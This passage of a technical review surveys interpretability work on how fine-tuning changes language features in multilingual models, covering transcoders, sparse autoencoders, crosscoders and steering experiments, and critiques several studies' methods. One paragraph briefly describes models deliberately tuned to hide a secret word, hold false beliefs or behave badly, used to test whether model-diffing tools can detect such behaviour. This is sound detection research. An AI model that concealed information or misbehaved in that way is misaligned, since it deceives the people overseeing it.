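The title refers to a second experiment, on academic subjects. A probe identified the subject of a question with over 85% accuracy, but no neuron had a share above 0.60 for any subject. Armstrong and colleagues argue that dedicated neurons develop only where tokens separate the training text into groups, as they do for Chinese and English but not for biology and physics. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it by varying the training text.

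In all three models, the Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the final layers, while the English and code neurons were spread evenly across layers. Tang and colleagues had found language-specific neurons in both the early and final layers of LLaMA-2, a base model. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that instruction tuning absorbs the early neurons into the shared representation.

This comparison cannot support a claim about tuning, because the models, languages and selection methods all differ. Armstrong and colleagues themselves call it indirect. BLOOM, also a base model, is a counterexample, since Tang and colleagues found specialised neurons in its last layers but not its first. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* similarly reports that Aya-23's language-specific neurons for mixed-language text are in the final layers, but Aya-23 has no public base checkpoint. Running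 Armstrong and colleagues' measurement on the public base versions of their three models would be a much better test.

The alignment results don't show the same shift either. In the last layer of Zhang and colleagues' model, language-specific and language-related neurons both became rarer after alignment, and general neurons became more common. Different kinds of tuning may well affect the last layers differently.

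### Following features with a cross-layer transcoder

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, followed features instead of neurons. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it uses the input to a feed-forward block to predict the block's output. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature from one layer contribute to the outputs of all later blocks as well. If $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the input to the block in layer $\ell$, the features and predicted outputs are

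$$\mathbf{z}_\ell=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\mathbf{h}_\ell+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}),\qquad
\hat{\mathbf{m}}_{\ell'}=\sum_{\ell\le\ell'}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to\ell'}\mathbf{z}_\ell+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}.$$

With a separate SAE for each layer, a French signal that persists through ten layers may appear as ten different features. A cross-layer transcoder can represent it as one feature, which makes it easier to trace how features affect one another and the output.

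Harrasse and colleagues trained nine small models themselves, so they knew exactly what text was in the training data. Eight were trained on mixtures with 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English and the rest divided equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The ninth was trained without English. The larger models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and the smaller ones have four layers.

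In the 12-layer models, features were more language-specific in the early and late layers and more shared in the middle layers, whatever the language mixture. The measure was how evenly each feature's activity was divided among the languages. The model without English had the same pattern, so the sharing in the middle layers doesn't depend on English as a common language. The four-layer models didn't show this pattern.

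The paper also reports that as the share of English grew from 20% to 90%, the overlap between English-specific features and those specific to other languages rose from about 77% to 84%. These figures don't fit the paper's definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature can be specific to two languages only if those sequences are split exactly in half between them, so the overlap should be close to zero.

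Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-layer model separately on Arabic, German and Chinese. They then continued training the original transcoder on each tuned model's activations. Because each new transcoder starts from the original, feature 100 in one corresponds to feature 100 in the other, and the cosine similarity of their directions measures how much the feature's direction has changed.

Features changed most in the late layers and hardly at all in the first. In the last layer, features with a similarity below 0.5 before and after fine-tuning tended to make the language of the fine-tuning data more probable. Their direction vectors were also longer than before, which Harrasse and colleagues interpret as stronger activation. Fine-tuning on German also changed some Arabic features.

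The comparison doesn't control for the effect of further training, which would change a transcoder somewhat even if the model stayed the same. Late-layer features may be the least stable. Training the transcoder for just as long on the original model's activations would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning. A similarity below 0.5 could also mean either that the old feature rotated or that training reused its place in the dictionary for something new.

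Harrasse and colleagues then looked at why the models did worse in some languages. Given *The opposite of "men" is "*, a model can use features that connect men and women or copy "men". In Arabic, the model trained on 90% English had no active group of men-and-women features and gave the wrong answer. Adding that group and suppressing the copying features corrected the answer. But the researchers tried strengths of up to 30 in each direction to find ones that worked, so the result shows that the features can produce the right answer but doesn't establish that their weakness was the only cause of the error.

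The tokenizer may also account for part of the gap. It splits some words into pieces that the early layers have to reassemble. The Arabic word for "radar", for example, is split into three. After fine-tuning, features in the early layers reassembled words better in Arabic and German but worse in Chinese.

### Why separately trained dictionaries cannot settle the question

The four Tiny Aya variants (Global, Fire, Earth and Water) look like a natural experiment because they all come from the same base model. Farseen Shaikh and two teammates in Cohere Labs' open-science programme trained a separate autoencoder on layer 28 of each variant and classified the features by their activity across languages and scripts.

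| Variant | Language-specific | Script-specific | Universal | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 226 | 975 | 12,504 | 2,640 |
| Fire (South Asia) | 233 | 717 | 12,909 | 2,504 |
| Earth (Africa and West Asia) | 197 | 844 | 12,631 | 2,680 |
| Water (Asia-Pacific and Europe) | 203 | 832 | 12,518 | 2,791 |

The similar counts would make sense if regional tuning redistributed existing features and created few new ones. Shaikh and his teammates prefer this reading but say that the counts cannot establish it. Two models could each have 200 language-specific features without sharing any, and the features can't be matched by number, because feature 100 in Global's dictionary is unrelated to feature 100 in Fire's. The four autoencoders also have the same size, settings and training text, which would tend to make their totals similar anyway.

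The largest difference is that Fire has about a quarter fewer script-specific features than Global, which is odd for a model tuned on South Asian languages with many different scripts. This difference, too, may come from the autoencoder. Fire's autoencoder has more active features per token (154 against 140), and extra weak activations make features look more widely shared.

The models also limit what this comparison can show. All four are fine-tuned, so none is the "before" checkpoint. The regional variants include weights merged from Global, which makes them more alike. Earth is the variant for Africa, but the autoencoders' training text lacked six African languages.

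Matching the dictionaries afterwards is a partial remedy. For each Global feature, a researcher could look for the Fire feature with the most similar direction. A good match would suggest that the feature survived, but a poor match would be ambiguous, since one autoencoder may split a feature that the other keeps whole. The researcher would first need to match two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts, to see how many features fail to match even when the model is unchanged.

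### Using the base model's dictionary on the tuned model

A fairer approach is to keep one dictionary fixed. The researcher trains an SAE on a multilingual sample of the base model's activations, then applies it to the tuned model on the same sentences. The share of variance that it explains in language $L$ is

$$\mathrm{EV}_L=1-\frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in L}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in L}\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_L\|^2},$$

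where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_L$ is the mean activation in that language and model. Some fall after tuning is likely in every language, because the SAE never saw the tuned model. The telling number is the extra fall in the languages that the tuning targeted. If explained variance fell by 2 points in English and 12 in Thai, tuning probably moved the Thai activations in directions that the dictionary doesn't cover.

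If explained variance fell only slightly, and by the same amount in both languages, the old features would still explain most of the variance, and the researcher could compare their activity directly. A Thai feature that is active on the same tokens but twice as strongly has kept its direction, and only the model's use of it has changed. Lieberum and colleagues' transfer test on Gemma 2 9B suggests this approach is practical, but a multilingual study would need the result for each language.

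Even good reconstruction cannot rule out a new feature. If a new direction for Thai carried 1% of the variance, missing it completely would lower explained variance by only one percentage point, yet the model might depend on it.

It can therefore help to start from the tuned model instead. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes training an SAE on a chat model and then using latent scaling, which finds the multiple of each feature that best fits each model's activations. For a feature with activation $f_t$ and direction $\mathbf{d}$, the best multiple for activations $\mathbf{x}_t$ is

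$$\beta=\frac{\sum_t f_t\,\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_t}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2\sum_t f_t^2}.$$

A feature with a multiple near 1 in the chat model and near 0 in the base model may be new to the chat model. The method can miss a feature that the chat model reuses in new contexts. The same post describes a "diff-SAE", trained only on the chat activation minus the base activation. Both methods found many more interpretable chat-specific features than a crosscoder did.

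### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a single dictionary for two models. Each feature has one activation but two directions, one for each model. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, give the standard version. For the activations $\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{x}^{\text{ft}}$ of the base and fine-tuned models at the same token,

$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{BatchTopK}\!\left(\tfrac12\left(W_e^{\text{base}}\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}+W_e^{\text{ft}}\mathbf{x}^{\text{ft}}\right)\right),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{m}=W_d^{m}\mathbf{z},$$

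where $m$ is either model. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of features per token on average over a batch. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors together:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|\mathbf{x}^{\text{ft}}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{ft}}\|^2.$$

After training, researchers compare the lengths of a feature's two directions with the relative decoder norm,

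$$R_i^{\text{base}}=\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{ft}}\|}.$$

Together with the angle between the two directions, this gives a separate signature for most of the possible effects of fine-tuning. For a Thai feature, they would be:

| Effect of fine-tuning | $R^{\text{base}}$ | The two directions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | About 0.5 | Similar |
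| Stronger | Between 0 and 0.5 | Similar |
| Rotated | About 0.5 | Different |
| New | About 0 | Only the tuned model has one of any length |

A crosscoder trained on one layer cannot detect a feature that moved to another layer. The researcher would need to train it on several layers from each model to find such features.

### False positives and how to reduce them

The original crosscoders used an L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_i z_i(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{ft}}\|)$, instead of BatchTopK. This can make a strengthened feature look new. Suppose a feature contributes a signal of size $s$ to one model and the crosscoder reconstructs it with size $\hat s$. For this feature alone, training minimises $(s-\hat s)^2+\lambda\hat s$, so

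$$\hat s=\max\!\left(s-\frac{\lambda}{2},\,0\right).$$

If a Thai feature has a signal of 1 in the base model and 5 in the tuned model, and $\lambda=2$, the reconstructed sizes are 0 and 4. The relative norm is 0, so the feature appears to exist only in the tuned model, although the base model has it too. This error is especially serious in a study of multilingual tuning.

The L1 penalty also allows decoupling, in which the dictionary has two copies of a shared feature, one for each model. If the copies are always active together, their total penalty is the same as for a single shared feature, and each copy looks exclusive to one model. BatchTopK limits the number of active features, so two copies count twice toward the limit. Kassem and colleagues use BatchTopK for these reasons.

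In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also report that features exclusive to one model tend to be active very often and to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. One of their remedies is to reserve some features for signals that both models share and let more of these features be active, which keeps the exclusive features from representing shared signals.

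BatchTopK has the opposite weakness. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction loss for both models, so training favours shared features and may assign no feature to a rare change in one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore divides the dictionary in advance into shared features, features for model A and features for model B, where a feature for one model has no direction in the other.

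They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two models. The divided dictionary recovered more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder, but usually also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. This tradeoff is sensible for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm. The method is less suited to studying whether tuning creates language features, because the dictionary sets aside space for new features whether or not there are any. Testing each candidate with latent scaling would help.

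Kassem and colleagues' own version is for narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small and rare. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and adds a loss for the difference between the models, $\Delta=\mathbf{x}^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\left\|\Delta-(W_d^{\text{ft}}-W_d^{\text{base}})\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf{0}\\ \mathbf{z}_\Delta\end{bmatrix}\right\|^2.$$

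The zeros remove the shared features, so only the remaining features, $\mathbf{z}_\Delta$, can explain the difference. The training text includes answers from each model, which makes the effects of tuning more common in the data. In ten models tuned to do things such as hold false beliefs, hide a secret word or behave badly, the method found features that could bring out or suppress the trained behaviour.

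None of those ten models was tuned for a language. Shaikh and his teammates have announced a crosscoder study comparing the Tiny Aya base model with each regional variant, but neither it nor any other crosscoder study of multilingual tuning seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Such a study would need its own training text. Kassem and colleagues, like Jiralerspong and Bricken, relied mainly on FineWeb, a collection of English web pages, and on chats that are mostly in English, so their dictionaries would probably have few features for Thai.

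A first comparison could take little work because a suitable crosscoder already exists. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* provides one for the middle layer of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, and Deng and colleagues have already found language-specific features in the base version. Researchers could run FLORES-200 through both models, pick out the crosscoder features that are active mainly on one language, and compare the length and angle of each feature's directions in the two models.

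## Language features and accuracy on multilingual tasks

A feature can control which language a model writes in without affecting whether the answer is right. Researchers can test whether language features matter for accuracy by checking whether the features are more active when the model does well, or by changing them and seeing whether its scores improve. Most of this work uses instruction-tuned models, unlike the steering experiments on output language.

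### Feature activity and answer quality

Cohere Labs tested whether the activity of Thai features correlated with answer quality in the 30 Thai answers that include the invented biography for Ayutthaya. For each answer from the instruction-tuned Tiny Aya Global, the researchers measured the activity of these features at layer 28 and had another language model, Cohere's Command A, grade the quality. The rank correlation was 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.41), which rules out a strong correlation but not a weak or moderate one.

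The Thai features were as active on hallucinated answers as on fluent ones, and about as active on human-written Thai from FLORES-200. Their activity dropped only on the one answer in which the model switched from Thai to another language.

Even a larger test of this kind might find nothing. A feature that responds to Thai in general is active on nearly all Thai text, so its activity varies little between Thai answers, which makes any correlation with accuracy hard to detect. The test also compares Thai answers only with one another, so it would not detect if they were worse than the English answers because the Thai features were too weak in all of them.

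Feature diversity did correlate with one fault, repetition. The features active on an answer were less diverse when the answer was repetitive (correlation −0.41), which is unsurprising because repeated text activates the same features again. This measure doesn't help with factual errors such as the one about the actress.

In *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* (2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues looked for the cause of poor performance in Arabic. They trained autoencoders on layers 5, 13 and 21 of Gemma 2 2B, apparently the base version, and tested the model on indirect object identification, where it should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Accuracy in Arabic started at 50%, which is no better than guessing if the test compares only the two names.

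*Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* attributes the poor result to sparse feature activation and to the splitting of Arabic words into many tokens. These causes are hard to separate because a word split into four tokens may have its features spread across all four. Having few active features also does not necessarily mean poor performance. Gujarati has the fewest active features per token in Tiny Aya, but Cohere Labs explicitly declines to conclude that the model serves languages with few active features worse.

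Steering with a vector from the same task in another language, such as French, improved the Arabic results. This shows that information about the task can help across languages, but not that stronger Arabic features would help.

In their later work on small models, Harrasse and colleagues also attributed part of the gap to the tokenizer, which split many Arabic words even though they had trained it on equal amounts of text in five languages. If word splitting causes much of the gap in a language, stronger features in the last layers may do little to close it.

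### Strengthening three features per language

In *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, Wang and Koehn (2026) tested directly whether stronger language features improve accuracy. Their main model was Gemma-3-12B-it, an instruction-tuned model with 48 layers, and they used Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer.

The method runs 500 sets of parallel sentences from FLORES-200 through the model. For each feature $j$, it follows Deng and colleagues in computing $\Delta_j$, the difference in mean activation between the target language and the others. It then keeps the three features with the largest absolute differences. These can include a feature that is unusually inactive in the target language, in which case the method weakens that feature.

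The three differences form a sparse code $\mathbf{s}$, with zeros for every other feature. If $g$ is the autoencoder's decoder, the steering vector and the change to the hidden state are

$$\mathbf{v} = -g(-\mathbf{s}), \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}.$$

Wang and Koehn made this change after the last layer and only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produced its answer.

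The researchers used three multiple-choice benchmarks. In XCOPA, the model must choose which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect of a premise. In XNLI, it must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In PAWS-X, it must decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The sentences were in the target language, but the instructions, including the one to answer with a letter, were in English. The researchers took the letter with the highest model score as the answer.

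They chose the strength $\alpha$ separately for each language and benchmark using validation examples, then measured accuracy on other examples. The table shows averages over languages, in percent or percentage points.

| Benchmark | Languages | Guessing | No steering | Steered | Gain (95% interval) | Gain with $\alpha=0.6$ for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 9 | 50.0 | 54.50 | 65.78 | 11.28 (8.05 to 14.47) | 4.75 |
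| XNLI | 9 | 33.3 | 45.64 | 49.75 | 4.11 (1.72 to 6.42) | 1.61 |
| PAWS-X | 5 | 50.0 | 54.78 | 62.62 | 7.84 (6.67 to 8.99) | 5.13 |

The average gains are clearly larger than sampling noise, although the intervals treat the chosen values of $\alpha$ as fixed and leave out the uncertainty from tuning them. Using the same strength for every language shrinks the gains by between a third and three-fifths. On XNLI, the shared strength lowered accuracy by 10.25 points in Turkish and by more than 5 in German and Swahili.

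With tuned strengths, accuracy on XCOPA improved in all nine languages, from 1.5 points in Estonian to 17.5 in Italian. On XNLI, Spanish and French gained more than 11 points, Thai and Turkish did not change, and German lost 2.5. German had the largest gain on PAWS-X, at 12.9 points. Both tasks used the same German vector at different strengths, so if it simply made the model better at German, it should have helped with both.

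The researchers repeated the XCOPA test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another instruction-tuned model, with a different kind of autoencoder. Average accuracy rose from 58.83% to 62.17%. Chinese gained 11.75 points and accounted for almost two-fifths of the total improvement. Estonian, Swahili and Tamil, the kind of languages where improvement is most needed, gained between 0.5 and 1.25 points.

### A fixed shift between the letters

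The published equations are consistent with a simpler explanation than better use of the target language. The argument below is inferred from those equations, and Wang and Koehn did not run the experiments that would test it.

After the last layer, the model only has to normalise the hidden state and multiply it by the unembedding matrix. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be the difference between the unembedding rows for A and B, with the fixed weights of the normalisation included. The score for A minus the score for B is then

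$$m(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\mathrm{rms}(\mathbf{h})},$$

where $\mathrm{rms}(\mathbf{h})$ is the root mean square of the state's coordinates. This is always positive, so the model chooses A whenever $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}>0$. After steering, it chooses A whenever

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} > 0.$$

The second term is the same number for every question in a given language and benchmark. Steering therefore moves the threshold between A and B by a fixed amount. It can turn some A answers into B answers, or some B answers into A answers, but never both. It also does not change how the questions rank by $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$, so it adds no information about which questions should have the answer A. In XNLI, which has three answer letters, the vector likewise favours some letters over others by fixed amounts.

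Moving a threshold can still raise accuracy a lot if the model is biased towards one letter. Suppose the model chooses A when $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ is positive and B otherwise, and each letter is correct for half the questions. Suppose also that $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that its mean is 3 when A is correct and 1 when B is correct. The model then chooses A for nearly every question and gets about 58% right. Subtracting 2 from every value raises its accuracy to 84% without improving its ability to tell the two kinds of question apart.

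Gemma-3-12B-it's low scores without steering make a letter bias plausible. It scored less than 5 points above guessing on XCOPA and PAWS-X. In Japanese it scored 50.65% on PAWS-X, yet it solved 81% of the Japanese problems in MGSM, a school mathematics benchmark where it wrote out its answers. PAWS-X is designed to be tricky, but a model that can follow mathematics problems in Japanese probably understands more of the PAWS-X sentences than its score suggests. Wang and Koehn also prompted this chat model without its chat template, the markers that normally show where the user's message ends and the answer begins. Omitting these markers could easily disturb its choice of letter.

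The pattern across languages also fits the threshold explanation. A better threshold can recover only knowledge already present in the model's scores, which would explain why Qwen's accuracy rose so much in Chinese and so little in Estonian or Swahili. The letter bias can also differ between prompts, which would explain why German did better on one task and worse on another. The average XCOPA gain on the validation examples rose until $\alpha$ reached 1.4 and then declined. This would happen if a stronger push overshot the best threshold, but too strong a push could also reduce the gain for other reasons.

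Wang and Koehn point out that steering cannot have raised accuracy merely by changing the language of the response, because the possible answers were fixed letters. However, the fixed letters also make a threshold explanation possible.

MGSM requires the model to write out a solution, which seems to avoid the problem. With tuned strengths, steering raised average accuracy over German, Spanish, French and Japanese only from 80.5% to 81.1%, or by five correct answers in 800. The gain was larger, at 2.13 points, with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.6 for all four languages.

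If the researchers steered the model on MGSM in the same way as on the other benchmarks, the MGSM result cannot show how stronger language features would affect reasoning. The method adds the vector after the last layer, so no other layer processes it, and does not add it to later tokens. The vector can therefore directly change only the first token of the solution. This would produce a small gain whether or not language features matter for mathematics.

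### The decoder's constant term

The steering formula may also add something that has nothing to do with the chosen features. If $g$ includes the decoder's usual constant term, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$,

$$\mathbf{v} = -g(-\mathbf{s}) = \sum_j \Delta_j\mathbf{d}_j - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The sum is the intended signal from the three features. The remaining term, $-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, is the same for every language and is present even when no features are selected. Using $g(\mathbf{s})-g(\mathbf{0})$ would remove it.

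According to the paper's appendix, the researchers kept the decoder bias when they removed features one at a time, so this constant term does seem to be present. Removing the first, second or third feature lowered average XCOPA accuracy by 0.25, 1.25 and 0.39 points. These losses total 1.89 points, compared with a total gain of 11.28. The constant term could account for much of the rest. Redundancy among the features could also explain the gap, since removing one would do little harm if the other two still moved the threshold far enough.

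The results for individual languages are harder to explain as the effect of strengthening a language. Removing the top-ranked feature raised accuracy by 10.5 points in Estonian and 6 in Tamil, but lowered it by 7.25 in Thai and 5.5 in Chinese. The strongest "Estonian" feature was therefore preventing most of the possible gain in Estonian, which would make sense if it happened to push the letters in the wrong direction.

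Wang and Koehn varied the number of features from one to five, and accuracy changed little after the second or third. They did not try zero features, which would have isolated the constant term.

### What the controls rule out

The best argument against the threshold explanation is the result at layer 6. Wang and Koehn tried steering at every layer on the XCOPA validation set, and layer 6 gave an average gain of 13.9 points, compared with 13.4 at the last layer. A state changed at layer 6 still passes through 41 more layers, so its effect can differ from question to question, and the algebra for the last layer doesn't apply.

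However, steering at layer 6 could still mainly bias the model towards one letter, and two ways of correcting the same bias would probably produce similar gains. The researchers also steered only at the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the English instructions. Even at layer 6, this can change how the last position uses the model's representations of the Thai or Estonian sentences, but not the representations themselves.

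The researchers also replaced the steering vector with several other signals. The next table gives average accuracy in percent on the two benchmarks with full published figures.

| Added signal | XNLI | PAWS-X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 54.78 |
| Three features, compared with all other languages | 49.8 | 62.62 |
| Three features, compared with English | 48.6 | 63.36 |
| Whole state with features edited, compared with all other languages | 47.2 | 67.93 |
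| Whole state with features edited, compared with English | 46.8 | 67.72 |
| Whole state mapped towards English | 45.8 | 67.53 |
| Three coordinates of the hidden state | 45.8 | 55.20 |
| The hidden state itself, scaled | 45.6 | 54.75 |

Scaling the hidden state is not a useful control at the last layer, because the steered state is $(1+\alpha)\mathbf{h}$ and normalisation cancels the factor exactly. Answers can change only through rounding. The 0.03-point difference on PAWS-X is three answers in 10,000.

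The control with three coordinates is more informative. Without using an autoencoder, the researchers found the three hidden-state coordinates that differed most between the target language and the others, and added those differences. This barely helped, which suggests that not just any fixed vector can correct the letter bias. But a fixed vector works only if it has a large enough component along $\mathbf{w}$ with the right sign, and this one may not. The control also lacks the decoder's constant term, so its weak result can't show whether the features or the constant term made the difference.

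The results for the whole edited state are some evidence against the constant term as the full explanation. Wang and Koehn describe these variants in words, without a formula. If the added signal is the ordinary decoding of the edited features, and the autoencoder reconstructs $\mathbf{h}$ well, then

$$\mathbf{h}' \approx (1+\alpha)\left(\mathbf{h} + \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\sum_j\Delta_j\mathbf{d}_j\right).$$

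Normalisation again removes the factor in front, leaving the feature vector without any extra constant. This vector raised PAWS-X accuracy by 13 points, so the features may be enough on their own, unless reconstruction errors contributed to the gain. But the result is still close to a fixed vector, so the threshold explanation remains possible.

Mapping the state towards English worked almost as well as the main method on PAWS-X and better on XCOPA, although it failed on XNLI. These gains probably didn't come from making the model more Thai or German, since a push towards English had much the same effect. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) likewise found that steering towards English improved performance in smaller models, while the opposite vector caused a significant drop.

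In the last control, Wang and Koehn converted the Chinese text to pinyin and the Japanese text to Latin letters, but kept the original features and strengths. The activity of the selected features fell to between 0.3% and 42% of its original level, so these features depend heavily on the written form, as many language features do. The table shows the accuracy before and after steering.

| Benchmark and language | Original script | Romanised |
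|---|---|---|
| XCOPA, Chinese | 59.00 → 70.50 | 50.25 → 49.75 |
| XNLI, Chinese | 47.25 → 56.25 | 35.00 → 49.75 |
| PAWS-X, Chinese | 57.05 → 66.75 | 50.45 → 57.85 |
| PAWS-X, Japanese | 50.65 → 54.90 | 47.65 → 52.40 |

On XNLI, the Chinese vector helped more with pinyin than with Chinese characters, but on XCOPA it did nothing. A threshold shift can explain both results if the model's scores for pinyin still contained useful information on XNLI and almost none on XCOPA. If steering had instead restored a language signal that romanisation had weakened, it should have helped on XCOPA too.

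Several simple experiments could settle whether the gains reflect a better command of the language. Researchers could fit one threshold per language on the validation examples, without steering, and measure how much of the gain this reproduces. They could also swap the letters A and B, use the chat template, add only $-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, or steer Italian questions with the Thai vector. Until someone runs these experiments, the gains are good evidence that the intervention improves scores on these prompts, but only weakly support the claim that stronger language features improve a model's command of a language.

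### Transferring task features

Another approach strengthens features for the task and leaves the language features unchanged. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, hypothesize that a model may already have the computations a problem requires but activate them less reliably when the problem is in Korean or Thai.

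They tested two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each target language, they collected problems that the model solved in English but not in the target language. They recorded the most active SAE feature at every token of each solution, then kept the features that were most active at some token of a correct English solution but never in the failed solutions. They ranked these features by how many English solutions contained them and discarded the top half, which they considered too general, along with the bottom tenth.

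For each remaining feature $f$, they computed $w_f$, its mean activation on correct English solutions minus its mean on correct solutions in the target language. They then added

$$\Delta\mathbf{h} = \alpha\sum_f w_f\mathbf{d}_f$$

at layer 20 for every token that the model generated. They define this vector as the difference between two decodings, so the decoder's constant term cancels. Because they steer throughout a written solution, a fixed shift between answer letters cannot explain the results on mathematics.

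The main measure is the share of the gap that steering closes. In Gemma-2-9B-it, accuracy on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, was 56.91% in English and 49.20% in Korean. Steering raised the Korean figure to 52.41%, which closes 42% of the gap:

$$\frac{52.41-49.20}{56.91-49.20}\approx 0.42.$$

On average, steering closed 25–33% of the gap for this model on MATH500 and MGSM, with either English or Spanish as the reference language. On a multiple-choice psychology test, steering with English features closed only 2–14% of the gap. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering closed 55% of the gap between Korean and Spanish on MGSM, but this was a gain of only 2.4 points.

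Steering raised accuracy in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark, reference and target language. This consistency is impressive, but Song and colleagues apparently selected the features using the same problems on which they measured the gains, since they don't describe a separate set for selection. Korean features also improved results in Bengali and Telugu, but MGSM has the same problems in every language, so this doesn't test the features on new problems.

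The control results are mixed. The next table gives accuracy in percent for Gemma-2-9B-it on MATH500. The last two rows show accuracy in English after the researchers suppressed either the features they had chosen for each target language or the same number of random features. English accuracy was 56.91% before the intervention.

| Intervention | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.23 | 49.20 | 48.23 |
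| Add selected features | 49.20 | 52.41 | 51.77 |
| Add random features | 47.80 | 46.84 | 52.30 |
| Add the most frequent candidates | 45.98 | 45.66 | 47.91 |
| Subtract selected features | 46.62 | 47.27 | 46.95 |
| Suppress selected features in English | 54.02 | 50.16 | 52.09 |
| Suppress random features in English | 55.16 | 55.09 | 55.52 |

In Vietnamese, random features did slightly better than the selected ones. In Thai, the selected features added only three correct answers out of 311. The suppression results are more persuasive. Suppressing the selected features lowered English accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points, compared with 1.4 to 1.8 for random features, so the selected features evidently contribute to solving these problems in English.

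Most of the selected features are not language features. Of the 28 chosen for Korean, 25 were active on both English and Korean text, and some responded to words for the same idea in both languages, such as quantity or equality. These features were typically less active in Korean. Song and colleagues take this lower activity as support for their hypothesis, but the selection rule favours features that are less active in Korean, because it excludes any feature that was ever the most active one in a failed Korean solution.

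They also checked that the model didn't simply switch to the reference language. In 37 of the 40 settings, the share of text in the target language changed by less than 1.5 points. One exception is Vietnamese on MATH500 with Spanish as the reference. Vietnamese had the highest recovery of any language in Gemma-2-9B-it on this benchmark, at 54%, but the share of answers in Vietnamese fell from 99.7% to 96.8%, or by nine answers. The number of correct answers rose by seven, and some of this gain could come from answers that were no longer in Vietnamese.

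It is less clear that the features represent reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that were much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text, in models including the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B and 12B. Depending on the setting, between 45% and 90% of these features became more active when the researchers inserted a few words associated with them into text with no reasoning. The researchers analysed 248 of the remaining features and judged that none was a genuine reasoning feature. For each, a language model could write unrelated text that activated the feature, or reword a solution so that the feature stayed inactive.

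Strengthening three such features in the 12B model one at a time never improved accuracy. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Ma and colleagues selected features by comparing reasoning with other text, while Song and colleagues compared successes with failures, so the negative result doesn't apply directly to Song and colleagues' features. But it suggests that a feature most active on "per" or "=" may respond to those tokens without representing a step of reasoning. Strengthening such a feature could still help a model write a useful solution.

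Adding task features also seems to help little when the model barely understands the question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 95.2% of the MGSM problems in English and 15.2% in Swahili. Steering raised the Swahili score to 19.6%, closing only 6% of the gap with English.

### Steering compared with prompting

If language features mainly control the output language, they should help most on tasks where the model knows the answer but gives it in the wrong language. *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the base models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It compared three ways of setting the language: naming it in the prompt, changing the neurons that Kojima and colleagues' method selects, and adding the direction of one SAE feature.

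The first task was to translate English sentences into German, Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese. For the two steering methods, the prompt had "a target language" in place of the language's name. The results below are averages over the five languages.

| Model | Right language: prompt | Right language: neurons | Right language: SAE feature | BLEU: prompt | BLEU: neurons | BLEU: SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
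| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 5% | 96% | 30.9 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 25% | 91% | 34.8 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
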